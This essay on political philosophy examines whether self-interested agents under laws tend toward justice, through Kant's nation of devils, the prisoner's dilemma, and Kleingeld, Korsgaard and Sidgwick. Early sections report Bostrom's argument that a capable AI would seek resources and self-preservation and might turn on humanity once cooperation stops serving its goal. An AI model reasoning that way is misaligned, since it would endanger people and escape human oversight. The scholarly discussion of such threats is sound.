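# Whether self-interested rational agents living under institutions tend toward just outcomes

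## What is the claim that self-interested reasoning leads to justice?

Political philosophers have long asked how much people need to care about justice in order to end up with it, and some answer that they need to care very little. On this view, agents who pursue their own goals well under suitable laws already have reason to help one another, cooperate and accept fair rules. Versions of this idea appear in the social contract tradition of Thomas Hobbes, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant, who asked what terms of association people would agree to. John Rawls revived that tradition in the twentieth century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts similarly, from what almost any agent has reason to want, but concludes that a sufficiently capable agent would have reason to seize resources and remove whatever threatens it.

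"Self-interested" has a broad sense here. It covers any agent that acts to achieve its own goals, and those goals may be generous ones.

### Reasons, and the rules that change them

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a goal the agent already has. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), gives the example of an umbrella. Someone out in the rain who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put it up. They have no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes or they would like to get wet. Philosophers call this relation between an act and a goal "promotion". Putting up the umbrella promotes staying dry, for instance by making it more likely.

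Goals can be almost anything, but some things help with nearly all of them, so it is still possible to make general claims about what agents have reason to do. Money, for example, is useful to both a collector and a missionary. A convergent instrumental reason is an instrumental reason that agents have almost whatever their goals are. Someone who has vowed to live in poverty has no reason to get rich, but one such exception does not refute the general claim, which is only about almost all goals.

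An agent can also have a reason to do something and not do it. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad uses the example against Bostrom, but it applies equally to the claim that self-interested reasoning leads to justice, because showing that almost everyone would benefit from cooperating does not show that almost everyone will cooperate.

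Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a revised edition of his 1971 book, defines an institution as a public system of rules that sets out positions, rights and duties, with penalties for violations. His examples include parliaments, markets and systems of property. Institutions matter here because, when they have some means of getting their rules followed, they change what each agent gains or loses by an action. For example, hardly anyone has a reason to fill in a form declaring their earnings if there is no tax authority. Bostrom (2012) remarks in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* that filing a return may be a fairly convergent goal where such an authority exists, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things a person wants.

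So an institution can create a new convergent reason for people to do something that benefits others. Rawls thought legislators should aim for this. Ideally, he wrote, the rules lead people to further socially desirable ends by following their own predominant interests. He connected this idea with Jeremy Bentham's "artificial identification of interests" and Adam Smith's invisible hand.

### Five optimists and a pessimist

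Sharadin collects five philosophical arguments that use convergent instrumental reasons. On a common reading of Kant, people are limited and will sometimes need help whatever their goals, so each has reason to want a world in which people are disposed to help. Rawls argued that people want certain goods, such as liberties and income, whatever else they want, and that this interest would lead them to agree on principles of justice if they had to choose without knowing their own place in society. Christine Korsgaard holds that any rational agent has reason to value its own capacity for having goals, and she bases a case for morality on this. Mark Schroeder, who thinks all reasons for action depend on what promotes the agent's goals, accounts for moral reasons by pointing out that some acts could promote anyone's goals. Epistemic instrumentalists say that everyone has reason to believe what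 the evidence supports, because accurate beliefs are useful for nearly any goal.

These five arguments differ greatly in ambition. Only Rawls's is directly about the design of a society, and the last is about belief rather than conduct. Sharadin groups them because they all move from thin assumptions about goals to a substantive conclusion about reasons, and because those conclusions are welcome, which is why he calls the arguments optimistic. All are controversial.

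Bostrom's argument has the same form. He begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine might therefore care only about calculating the decimals of pi. He adds the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, improving their own reasoning and acquiring resources. Such an agent might cooperate with people as long as cooperation served its final goal. Bostrom writes that "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect that destroying humanity would let it calculate more decimals of pi.

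Sharadin says one might have thought that "the arc of instrumental reasons bends toward justice." If Bostrom is right, that thought depends on an unstated assumption that agents have goals like ours. Sharadin disagrees with Bostrom, objecting that for a great many goals, extreme resources are no more useful than moderate ones. Thorstad's paper shows that the dispute was still going on in 2026.

Sharadin also suggests, in a footnote to the line about the arc, that the optimists may expect good outcomes only when agents live within the right political institutions, and he refers the reader to Rawls. This is a large qualification to leave in a footnote, because it makes the optimists' claim depend on rules as well as reasons. It also brings them surprisingly close to Bostrom, who grants that one might be able to arrange a situation in which the best way for an agent to get what it wants is to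 promote human welfare. Both sides can then accept that what an agent has reason to do depends on its circumstances, but they disagree about whether anyone can count on those circumstances lasting.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Kant's argument, as Sharadin reports it, gives each person a reason to want a world where people help, but not obviously a reason to do any helping. Institutions might be needed because of this gap. The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example in game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), isolates the gap. Historians usually credit the dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with such a game at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners.

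In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers sit in separate cells and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting", and score the results so that higher numbers are better:

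| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better to defect in both cases, and so does Column, because the game is symmetrical. They both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

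Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices in which neither player could gain by switching alone. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0.

This reasoning depends only on the order of the payoffs, but their sizes matter if the game is repeated. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, so both do better by cooperating every round, which gives each of them 3.

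None of this depends on the players being selfish. The economist Ken Binmore (2007), who explains fairness through game theory, stresses in his lecture *The Origins of Fair Play* that using payoffs assumes only that players pursue their goals consistently, whatever those goals are. Two relief agencies, each devoted to a different famine, could face the same payoff table, and so could two people who want to trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap but would prefer a blue one. Both would rather swap than keep what they have, but each would like even more to keep their own cap and get the other's too.

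Rational players fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because it lacks the conditions that make cooperation rational. Binmore thinks it was a mistake for some scholars to see a paradox about rationality in this, like being puzzled that strong swimmers drown when their feet are encased in concrete. He also thinks human life mostly does not have the structure of this game.

An institution can supply one of the missing conditions. Suppose a court takes 3 points from anyone who defects. If the other player cooperates, a player now gets 3 points for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If the other player defects, a player gets 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Cooperation is now the better choice in both cases, even though the players' motives haven't changed.

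### Just, efficient and stable outcomes

It is easy to confuse efficiency, stability and justice. An outcome is efficient when no one can gain without someone else losing. It is stable, in Rawls's usage, when it is an equilibrium and departures from it set off tendencies that restore it. Justice is harder to define because people disagree about it, but Rawls thinks people with rival theories can agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and strike a proper balance between competing claims.

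In the original dilemma, without the court, three of the four outcomes are efficient: mutual cooperation and the two outcomes in which one player takes 5 and leaves the other with 0. Those two are efficient because the victim can gain only at the exploiter's expense. Mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome, and it is also the only stable one.

According to Rawls, serfdom may be efficient if no significant reform would help the serfs without making the landowners worse off, and a balance of hatred between hostile groups may be stable if each group believes any feasible change would be worse.

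An arrangement can be both stable and efficient and still be unjust. Suppose people are either blue or orange, and a blue and an orange regularly meet to divide ten coins. Each names a demand, and if the demands add up to more than ten, both get nothing. Everyone has come to expect blues to ask for six and oranges for four. An orange who asks for five gets nothing, and a blue who asks for five loses a coin, so nobody gains by departing from the custom. All ten coins are handed out every time, so none are wasted. But oranges get less only because of their colour. Cailin O'Connor (2025), a philosopher who models how social conventions evolve, uses rules of the form "blues get more and oranges get less" to show that an unfair rule can coordinate people efficiently once they can tell one another apart by group.

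### Four separate claims

The statement that self-interested reasoning leads to justice therefore contains several claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that rational agents will comply with just institutions that already exist, keeping the rules even when they would gain by breaking them. Such occasions are common. If the court in the example catches only half of all defectors, the average penalty falls to 1.5, so defecting against a cooperator yields 3.5, while cooperating yields 3. Rawls acknowledged that, short of having everyone else serve his own aims, an individual does best when all others act justly and he exempts himself as he pleases. Binmore describes the same temptation among foraging peoples, who share food on markedly equal terms but secretly hoard it when they think they can get away with it.

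It is a further claim that rational agents will build just institutions and keep them running. Someone has to pay for a court, for example, but everyone gains from it, including those who contribute nothing. Each person therefore has some reason to leave the work to others, and the same dilemma arises over creating and maintaining the institution. Rawls's "duty of justice" has two parts: people must comply with the just institutions that apply to them, and they must help establish new ones when doing so does not burden them too much. He presents this duty as a requirement that parties to a fair agreement would acknowledge, not as a prediction of what self-interested people do. That prediction would need a separate argument.

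Another claim is that the terms such agents agree on will be fair. Rawls describes society as marked by both an identity and a conflict of interests. Cooperation makes a better life possible for everyone, but each person would still prefer a larger share of the proceeds. The shared interest explains why people would want some agreement, but it does not determine which one. Rawls also notes that officials could administer a slave or caste society evenly and consistently, so following the rules faithfully is compatible with grave injustice.

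The boldest claim is that self-interested reasoning still leads to justice when one agent grows strong enough to escape the rules, which Bostrom denies. The optimists mostly had human beings in mind, and the argument attributed to Kant explicitly relies on human limits, since everybody sometimes needs help. Bostrom concedes that rivals with similar powers complicate an agent's reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands. The disagreement is therefore sharpest when agents are so unequal that one can safely dominate the rest. If no court can punish that agent, its payoff for defecting against a cooperator is still 5.

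## Did Kant think self-interest could sustain a just state?

Two of Kant's claims, read together, suggest that he expected self-interest to make people obey a just state, but not to make rulers just or help anyone work out what justice requires. Even an ordinary state can have someone beyond the reach of the law, because no court can punish the person who controls the courts. Kant thought the hardest problem in politics was finding someone who would stay just in that position. Eleven years later, he claimed that even devils could have a well-ordered state, provided they were intelligent. Scholars disagree about what this second claim means.

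### Rivalry and the need for law

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant looks for a pattern in history that nobody intended. In nine theses, he writes of Nature as if it had plans for the human race, although individuals pursue their own purposes, often in conflict with one another.

In the fourth thesis, Kant calls the driving force unsocial sociability. People want to live together because they feel more fully human in company. But each also wants everything to go his own way, and expects others to resist him because he knows he is inclined to resist them. So he competes for rank among fellows "whom he cannot tolerate but from whom he cannot withdraw." Kant says that without vanity, greed and the lust for power, people would live like shepherds in Arcadia, affectionate and content, and their talents would never develop.

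Rivalry so far explains why people develop their talents, but not how their society could become just. In the fifth thesis, Kant turns to law. He holds that talents develop best in a society where people go on competing but law sets exact limits, so that each person's freedom is compatible with everyone else's. A perfectly just constitution would combine this freedom with irresistible power to enforce the limits. People love their freedom too much to accept such constraint gladly, but they have to accept it, because their passions make it impossible for them to live side by side for long without law. Under law, the same passions have good effects. Kant compares people to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each has to reach upward for the air and light that its neighbours are taking, while a tree standing alone puts out branches at random and grows crooked.

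This argument starts from rivalry, whereas the argument about helping others starts from human weakness. The trees show how rivals can benefit one another without meaning to, but they are a poor model of justice, since in a real forest the shade of the tallest trees kills many of the seedlings below. Kant's civil society, unlike the forest, has a power that holds every competitor to the same limits. Need gives people a reason to want some such power, but a tyrant could also stop them from killing one another, so need alone doesn't explain why the power would be just.

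### A master who needs a master

In the sixth thesis, Kant argues that a person, as a reasonable being, wants a law that limits everyone's freedom, but his selfish impulses tempt him to exempt himself from it wherever he can. He therefore needs a master to break his will and make him obey rules under which everyone can be free. The master must also be human, so he feels the same temptation and needs a master too. Electing a group of rulers doesn't help, since each of them will abuse his freedom if nobody above him enforces the law. The chain of masters never ends unless some ruler is "just in himself, and yet a man."

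The same gap exists in the court that rescued the prisoner's dilemma, since nothing in that example explained why the judge would bother to punish defectors, or why he would refuse a bribe. (Game theorists took up the question of who enforces the rules on the enforcers again in the twentieth century.)

Kant says a complete solution is impossible, because human beings are crooked wood from which "nothing perfectly straight can be built." Even to come close, people would need a correct idea of the constitution they were aiming at, long experience and, above all, "a good will ready to accept such a constitution." He expects the three to come together very late, if at all, and after many failures. This thesis differs from the two before it by requiring a good will. Rivalry and need can push people into a state whatever their motives, but a ruler with a good will accepts limits he could safely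 ignore.

Later in the essay, Kant offers rulers a selfish reason to behave better. A state that stops citizens from seeking their own welfare in their own way damages its commerce and so loses power abroad. Competition between states therefore pushes rulers to loosen their restrictions, though Kant adds that this assumes they know their own interest. The incentive is real, but it gives even a ruler who understands his interests perfectly no reason to respect people whose freedom adds nothing to trade or taxes.

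### The nation of devils

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant considered the common objection that only angels could maintain a republic. He replied that the problem of forming a state is soluble "even for a race of devils, granted that they have intelligence." *Kant's Theory of Peace* (Kleingeld 2006) explains that by a republic he meant a state under the rule of law in which citizens legislate through representatives and the branches of government are separate.

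Kant then asks how to design a constitution for a multitude of rational beings who all need general laws for their own preservation, though each is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. The constitution must make their private intentions check one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no evil intentions. Kant says this must be possible, because it requires only knowing how selfish inclinations work and no moral improvement. The state would make each of them, "if not a morally good man, yet at least a good citizen."

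Selfish forces might cancel out, as they would if a hundred devils kept goats and each wanted to steal from the others while keeping his own goats safe. When a thief is caught, he is the only one who wants thieves to go free. The other ninety-nine want him punished because he might rob them next. When they catch another thief, the first one joins the majority against him. Each devil wants an exception for himself, but the other ninety-nine oppose it, so the goats stay where they are even though nobody is honest.

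But Kant's mechanism works only while the opposing forces are fairly evenly matched. If sixty devils agree to rob the other forty, the forces no longer cancel. A constitution for devils would have to prevent such lasting majorities or limit what they could do, and someone would have to enforce the limits.

### The moral politician

In an appendix to the same essay, Kant considers how a just constitution could come about in practice. Even if every individual wanted one, they might not get it, because something has to unite their separate wills into a common will. He concedes that we can count only on force to start a state. And we can't expect someone who has just forced a wild multitude into one people to have the character to let them write their own laws. Worldly critics conclude that rulers never give up power and that plans for just constitutions are empty.

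Kant describes a moral politician, who practises politics only in ways compatible with morality. If the constitution is defective, he has a duty to correct it as soon as possible, even if this harms his own interests. He may postpone reform while hostile neighbours threaten to conquer the state, and a despotic state may govern itself along republican lines until its people become capable of making their own laws. His opposite, the political moralist, shapes morality to suit statesmen. Kant attributes to such people maxims such as seizing power first and finding an excuse afterwards, and setting opponents against one another.

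Kant adds that political expediency alone gives no certain answer about which form of government will last. He says history contains failures of every kind except the true republic, an idea that "can occur only to a moral politician." This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the devils passage, because it implies that devils might obey a republic but would never have thought of one.

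Kant's 1784 and 1795 essays seem to disagree mostly because they address different problems. The 1784 problem is to find a perfectly just constitution, including a just person at the top. Kant says that a complete solution is impossible and that the attempt requires a good will. The 1795 problem is to get lawful public behaviour out of selfish citizens, which he says must be solvable without moral improvement. The devils passage in the later essay does not mention the ruler, and selfish people "compel one another to submit to compulsory laws." The ruler returns in the appendix, where he again has to act against his own interest. In both essays, rivalry explains how people become orderly but not why the ruler would be just.

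Kant changed his mind about what might restrain rulers. Kleingeld points out that in the 1780s he relied on their enlightened self-interest to bring about peace. In the 1790s, after the French Revolution, he added other forces, such as citizens' reluctance to vote for wars they would have to pay for. A republic therefore makes the ruler answerable to the citizens. Kant even saw a route to a republic that did not depend on a virtuous ruler. On his interpretation, Louis XVI had exhausted his finances, had to turn to the people for help and thereby handed over sovereignty. But nobody could plan a constitution around a king making such mistakes.

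### For the devils or by them?

Most Kant scholars deny that Kant's example of a nation of devils makes justice a product of self-interest. According to *Evil, yet righteous* (Bark 2025), they usually separate the question of why people obey the law from the question of what makes the law right. Ludwig (2002) held that people can obey legal rules from any motive, including selfish ones. Flikschuh (2000) argued that the variety of motives matters only for enforcement and does not support self-interest as the ground of justice.

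A security camera that deters a shoplifter illustrates the distinction. The camera explains why he leaves the goods on the shelf, but not why they belong to the shopkeeper, and it would work just as well if the shopkeeper had stolen them. Bark accepts the distinction and concludes that a devil who keeps just laws purely from self-interest is righteous in the legal sense, however wicked his intentions, because Kant's concept of right covers only outward conduct.

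This reading fits what Kant says about the moral politician, and it makes him a much more cautious optimist than the devils passage alone suggests. If self-interest explains only why people obey the law, it will sustain unjust laws as readily as just ones, provided someone enforces them.

It also leaves open where the devils would get a just constitution. William Clohesy proposed an answer in 1995, which Bark examines in another 2025 paper, *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?* Clohesy stresses that Kant calls the problem soluble *for* devils, not *by* them. His devils have only understanding, the ability to work out which means lead to which results, so they could not devise a constitution based on moral principles. But if a wise and very patient lawgiver gave them one, they would see that it served their interests better than any other system. Kant's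 wording gives Clohesy some support, since he asks "how are we to order their affairs," as if the designer stood outside the group. But this lawgiver is the just master of the sixth thesis, whom Kant had thought human beings could hardly hope to find.

Otfried Höffe argues that prudence alone would lead Kant's devils to cooperate for mutual advantage. Bark objects that the devils have evil intentions, and that beings willing to enslave and kill one another for gain would be more likely to end in barbarism than to reason their way out of it. Kant's description partly supports both views. The devils need general laws to survive, so each has a reason to want a state. But each also wants to exempt himself from those laws, so he has a reason to leave the burden of building the state to the others.

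### Could the devils get away with it?

Even with a constitution in place, enforcement is a problem. Bark argues that devils who had only understanding would break the law whenever they saw the slightest chance of escaping punishment, and that the first violation would probably set off others until no state was left. To prevent this, a judge would have to apply the law as reliably as a law of nature, which would make him "as omniscient and omnipotent as God himself." He would also have to punish even the most trivial offences harshly, and Bark thinks he would look more like a sadistic despot than a patient lawgiver.

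Bark directs this argument at Clohesy's devils in particular. He points out that Kant says devils would need understanding, not that they would have nothing else. Saying that a musician needs to read music does not mean that the musician can do no other kind of thinking. Bark's devils can set their own ends and reason morally, which is why they are responsible for what they do. Creatures with understanding alone would be more like animals or machines and could not be evil. But it is not clear that this richer reason makes Bark's devils any easier to govern. By definition they always act from self-interest, so a crime they could commit undetected should tempt them as much as it tempts Clohesy's.

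However, punishment can deter even when it is uncertain. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. If a court catches a proportion *p* of defectors and fines each of them *F* points, a player expects to lose by defecting once *p* × *F* exceeds 2. A court that catches half of them needs a fine above 4, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine above 20. Intelligent devils would therefore obey a fallible judge unless they were certain to escape detection, although the size of the fines supports Bark's point about harshness.

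Bark's chain reaction is plausible too. Suppose a hundred devils live under a judge who knows of every offence but can try only ten cases a day, and the fine is 5 points. A devil who breaks the law while everyone else keeps it is sure to be tried and ends up with 0 points instead of 3. If all hundred break it, each has a one-in-ten chance of being tried. Breaking the law then yields 0.5 points on average (1 point minus a tenth of the 5-point fine), while keeping it yields 0. Obedience and lawlessness are each stable once they are general, so the judge's knowledge of every offence is not enough to end lawlessness once it has spread.

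The judge is likely to have the least to fear. If he is a devil, he is as eager as the others to exempt himself from the law and much better placed to do it. Ordinary policing may be enough to keep the goats safe, but it does not solve the problem of the master, who also needs someone to hold him to the law.

### Is Kant's state designed for the wicked?

David James argued in 2012 and 2013 that Kant's theory of radical evil shaped his liberalism. As Molloy explains in *Reading Kant in the Light of Political Theology*, radical evil is a tendency in every human being to put self-love ahead of the moral law, rather than a love of wickedness for its own sake. James thinks the theory led Kant to tolerate large economic inequalities, which make some people dependent on others and encourage vice. A state that was just by Kant's standards would then make it impossible, or at least very unlikely,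 for its citizens to be virtuous.

James relies mainly on the devils passage, which he takes to show that a republic suits evil beings and that they could agree to it and keep it going. Von Platz replies in *Kant and the Question of Economic Inequality* that even if this were true, it would not show that Kant derived his principles of justice from what suits evil beings. On von Platz's simpler reading, Kant is only answering the worry that a republic would need citizens as good as angels. Justice requires outward conformity, which coercion can secure, so a just republic does not need exceptionally virtuous citizens. Von Platz adds that Kant could allow the state to limit inequality wherever it threatened people's autonomy.

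Von Platz also cites the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant's main work on law, where Kant says that people need a public legal order however well-disposed and law-abiding they are. For example, two honest neighbours can disagree about where their boundary runs, and without a court neither has to accept the other's judgment.

This seems to settle what justifies the state. James could have found better evidence in the sixth thesis, where Kant says that people need a master because they abuse their freedom. But that explains why the law must be enforced, not what it should require. If von Platz is right, people with better motives would still need institutions, and the fact that devils could live in a state would not prove that it was just.

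### What does nature guarantee?

The devils appear in the part of *Perpetual Peace* on what Kant calls the guarantee of perpetual peace. He describes three pressures. The threat of war forces each people to organise itself as a state. Differences of language and religion keep states from merging into a single despotism. Trade gives states a financial reason to prevent wars. Kant says the guarantee is not certain enough for anyone to prophesy peace, but is clear enough for practical purposes and makes working for peace a duty rather than the pursuit of a fantasy. Luigi Caranti has nonetheless read this account as a prediction about human history.

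Thorpe (2019) argues in *Kant on the 'Guarantee of Perpetual Peace'* that Kant's guarantee is meant to show that lasting peace is really possible. He compares it with a remark of Kant's about dice. Any single throw may come up six, but Kant denied that a die could always come up six unless something, such as loading, made it do so. The chance of ten sixes in a row is about one in sixty million, and the chance of an unbroken run approaches zero as the throws continue. Similarly, peace may be possible at every moment without perpetual peace being possible, unless something keeps producing it. Republics, international institutions and trade would secure perpetual peace, as loading a die secures sixes, but nothing ensures that they will come about.

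Paul Guyer considers the argument about dice fallacious, because an outcome can be possible without being necessary, but he agrees with Thorpe that Kant does not present peace as inevitable. Henry Allison reads Kant's guarantee of peace as a little stronger, since the example of the devils shows that the problem has a solution and unsocial sociability pushes people to find it. Even on Allison's view, this shows only that the goal is attainable. Kant's 1784 essay is easier to read as a theory of inevitable progress, although there too he admits that we can see very little of nature's path and hopes that his history will offer a consoling view of the future.

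Kleingeld also treats the guarantee as encouragement for people who are trying to act morally. She stresses that Kant knew a peace based on self-interest is fragile. For peace to last, people must come to support it because it is right. Kant expected the fragile peace to help bring this about by freeing money for education and giving people time to see the justice of arrangements they had first accepted out of prudence. In a footnote to *Perpetual Peace*, he suggests that law might also help, because everyone believes he would respect what is right if he could expect others to do the same, and government gives him part of that assurance. Someone who believes this is already different from a devil, who would exploit other people's honesty.

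Self-interest has promoted peace less reliably than Kant hoped. Kleingeld notes that democracies have been as prone to war with non-democracies as non-democracies have been with one another. The citizens of a very powerful state may reasonably calculate that a war against a weak one would benefit them. Molloy adds that the balance between states depends on all of them calculating their interests correctly, and that one serious mistake could destroy it. He thinks only a belief in providence, which Kant considered practically necessary but impossible to prove, could compensate for this weakness. Thorpe's reading requires less faith but offers less assurance. On either reading, Kant is addressing people who already accept a duty to work for peace and want to know whether the work is futile, a concern that purely self-interested devils would not have.

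## Does every rational agent have reason to help and respect others?

Kant thought the duty his devils ignore came from reason, not from nature or the state, and so applied to every being capable of acting on principles. If he was right, institutions would only have to reinforce reasons every citizen already had. Korsgaard and Schroeder, in very different ways, also start from the bare idea of an agent with goals and look for reasons to treat other people well.

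### Kant's comfortable man

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant imagines a man whose life is going well and who sees others struggling with hardships he could easily relieve. He takes nothing from them and does not envy them, but he does not want to contribute to their welfare. His maxim, Kant's term for the principle a person acts on, is never to help. Kant tests this maxim with the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, which tells people to act only on maxims they can at the same time will as universal laws.

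The man first imagines a world in which everyone follows his maxim. Some maxims fail this test. For example, a borrower who plans to promise repayment falsely cannot coherently imagine everyone in need doing the same, because nobody would believe such promises and so nobody would lend. The maxim of never helping passes this test. Kant even thinks the human race would do better in a world where nobody helps than in one where people chatter about benevolence and cheat whenever they can.

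But the man must also be able to *will* this world. Kant holds that anyone who wills an end, so far as he is rational, also wills the necessary means within his power. The man will sometimes need help to achieve his ends. If he made his maxim a law, he would give up all hope of the help he wants, so Kant concludes that his will would conflict with itself.

Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, explains why even a man who needs nothing today has to care about help. People cannot predict what ends they will have or what those ends will require. A healthy man of thirty, for example, does not know whether he will one day want to learn Greek or need to be carried down a flight of stairs. A rational person therefore wills the means to his possible future ends in general, and because his powers are limited, those means include other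 people's help.

### Prudence or consistency?

This argument can sound like a warning that those who refuse to help others will get no help themselves. Schopenhauer took it as an appeal to self-interest, and the common reading that Sharadin reports is similar. But the man's refusal does not bring about the world he imagines. Suppose everyone in a village needs help once a year and is asked for it once a year, and that a villager loses 2 points by giving help and gains 10 by receiving it. Each villager gains 8 points a year if everyone helps, and nothing if nobody does. A man who refuses while the others go on helping gains 10. He has an instrumental reason to want his neighbours to help, but no such reason to help them unless they would retaliate if he refused.

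Kant seems to have seen this. He grants that the false promise might be compatible with the borrower's entire future welfare, but says the question is whether it is right. He also observes that people who break a duty want the rule to stay in force for everyone else, but make an exception for themselves. In a footnote on the Golden Rule, he says that many people would gladly go without others' help if that excused them from giving any. He thinks this shows that the Golden Rule cannot be the basis of a duty to help, so he can hardly have meant his own argument to depend on whether people like that bargain.

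On Kleingeld's reading, the test is whether a person could will two things at once without contradicting himself. The comfortable man would have to will that nobody help anybody while also willing the means to his own future ends, as every limited rational being does. It does not matter whether his refusal would lead others to refuse. Someone who jumps a queue has a similar problem, even if the queue would not collapse, because he relies on others to wait but will not wait himself.

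Korsgaard locates the contradiction elsewhere. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, she argues that a person who tries to universalise an immoral maxim wills that his own purpose be thwarted. This account fits false promises, since a person can get money by lying only where people trust promises. It fits killing less well, as Korsgaard admits, because a man who kills out of hatred could still be rid of his enemy in a world where everyone did the same. Kleingeld replies that the killer would also will that others end his life, and with it his pursuit of every other end. But her reply assumes that somebody is able to kill him, so on her account the ban on killing seems to depend on the agent's vulnerability, just as the duty to help depends on his need.

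### An agent that never needs help

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) thought the argument for helping failed even for some human beings. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he imagines a man so independent that he would endure any privation rather than accept aid. He adds that a strong man might calculate that he and others like him would gain if everyone were an egoist, because benevolence would bring them "more trouble than profit." In the village, a man who needs help only once in ten years gains an average of 1 point a year from the practice of helping and loses 2, so he has an instrumental reason to prefer a village of egoists. He can say so openly because he is not asking for an exception for himself.

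Kleingeld replies that the independent man, who would neither give nor accept help, is irrational because he sets himself ends and rejects the means that some of them require. But Kant says that a person can always escape the demand to take a means by giving up the end. The independent man could therefore abandon any project he could not finish alone, which might narrow his life but would not obviously make it inconsistent.

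The strong man is harder to answer. He will rarely need help, but he will want it when he does, and on Kleingeld's reading that is enough to produce a contradiction. But people often support a rule knowing that it will sometimes get in their way. A driver can vote for a lower speed limit without contradicting herself, even if she expects to resent it when she is late. If the strong man can will a world without help in the same way, there is no contradiction. Kleingeld would have to show that a rational will cannot give up some of the means to its ends in order to gain other means.

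An agent that can do for itself anything others could do for it, and knows this will never change, has no instrumental reason to want a helpful world. It also does not contradict itself by willing a world without help, since help is not a means to any of its ends. So neither reading gives it a reason to help anyone. The readings give different results if the agent is slightly unsure that it will never need help. A one-in-a-million chance of needing help worth 10 points gives it an instrumental reason worth 0.00001 points, which almost any disadvantage of helping would outweigh. The consistency test does not weigh probabilities this way, so the mere possibility of needing help may be enough for a contradiction.

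This result is awkward for Kant, who insisted that the moral law holds for all rational beings and warned against deriving it from particular features of human nature. The test may apply to everyone, but it yields a duty to help only for those who might need help themselves. Kant contrasts such beings with God, who can bring something about just by willing it. But a much less powerful agent could also escape the argument if nobody else had anything to offer it.

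### From one's own ends to everyone's

Kant has another argument, which does not depend on need. He says that rational beings are ends in themselves, meaning their worth does not depend on their usefulness to anyone. He concludes that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity he means the capacity to set and pursue ends by reason, so the principle is not limited to humans. It requires more than leaving other people alone. If another person is an end in himself, Kant says, his ends must also be mine as far as possible. That would give even the self-sufficient agent a reason to help.

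Christine Korsgaard published an influential reconstruction of this argument in 1986. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates it and answers some of her critics. It can be set out using a woman who spends her weekends restoring a wooden boat:

1. As a rational agent, she cannot decide to restore the boat unless she takes this to be a good thing to do.
2. Being drawn to something does not make it good, and she would have made no mistake if she had preferred bicycles.
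3. She must therefore be treating her own rational choice as what makes the restoration worth pursuing.
4. In doing so, she sets a value on herself as a being who can choose ends.
5. Other people can choose ends too, so she must set the same value on them, by respecting their choices and helping them with their projects.

Sharadin counts Korsgaard's argument as one about instrumental reasons, but its central claim is that valuing anything presupposes valuing oneself. The woman does have an instrumental reason to look after her capacity to choose ends, because without it she would restore no boats. That reason resembles the one Bostrom thinks almost any agent has to keep itself in existence, and it does not extend to anyone else's capacity.

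Critics asked why the source of something's value must itself be valuable. Hunger makes bread valuable, for example, but nobody wants to be hungry. Korsgaard no longer relies on that general principle. She now says that valuing people means treating what matters to them as mattering. The woman who gives up her weekends to the boat only because it interests her is already valuing herself in this way.

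The last step has caused the most trouble. *Valuing humanity*, a paper on Kierkegaardian worries about Korsgaard's view, points out that the earlier steps show only that each of us must value our own humanity. In the 1990s, Korsgaard tried to close the gap by arguing that reasons are public, so that whatever has force as a reason for one person can have force for another. A man who tells a stranger "you're standing on my foot" does expect his pain to matter to the stranger. But one can understand another person's reason without sharing it. A chess player can see why her opponent has reason to attack her queen, but this gives her no reason to help him.

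In *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, De Maagt (2018) agrees with the critics of the publicity argument but finds another argument, from the sufficiency of agency, in Korsgaard's earliest and latest work. On this argument, if being an agent is enough to make my ends count, it must be enough to make anyone else's count too.

### Voting in the kingdom of ends

Korsgaard's 2021 version of the step depends on a distinction between two ways of valuing a capacity. Someone who prizes her own intelligence as a valuable property might avoid brain-damaging drugs and practise mathematics without caring about anyone else's intelligence. Korsgaard has doubts even about this. Sir Walter Elliot, the vain baronet in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, prizes his own good looks and tends to like other handsome people. Citizenship is different because it gives a person a standing to do certain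 things, such as vote. If I say I may vote because I am a citizen, I cannot sensibly deny that your citizenship gives you a vote too.

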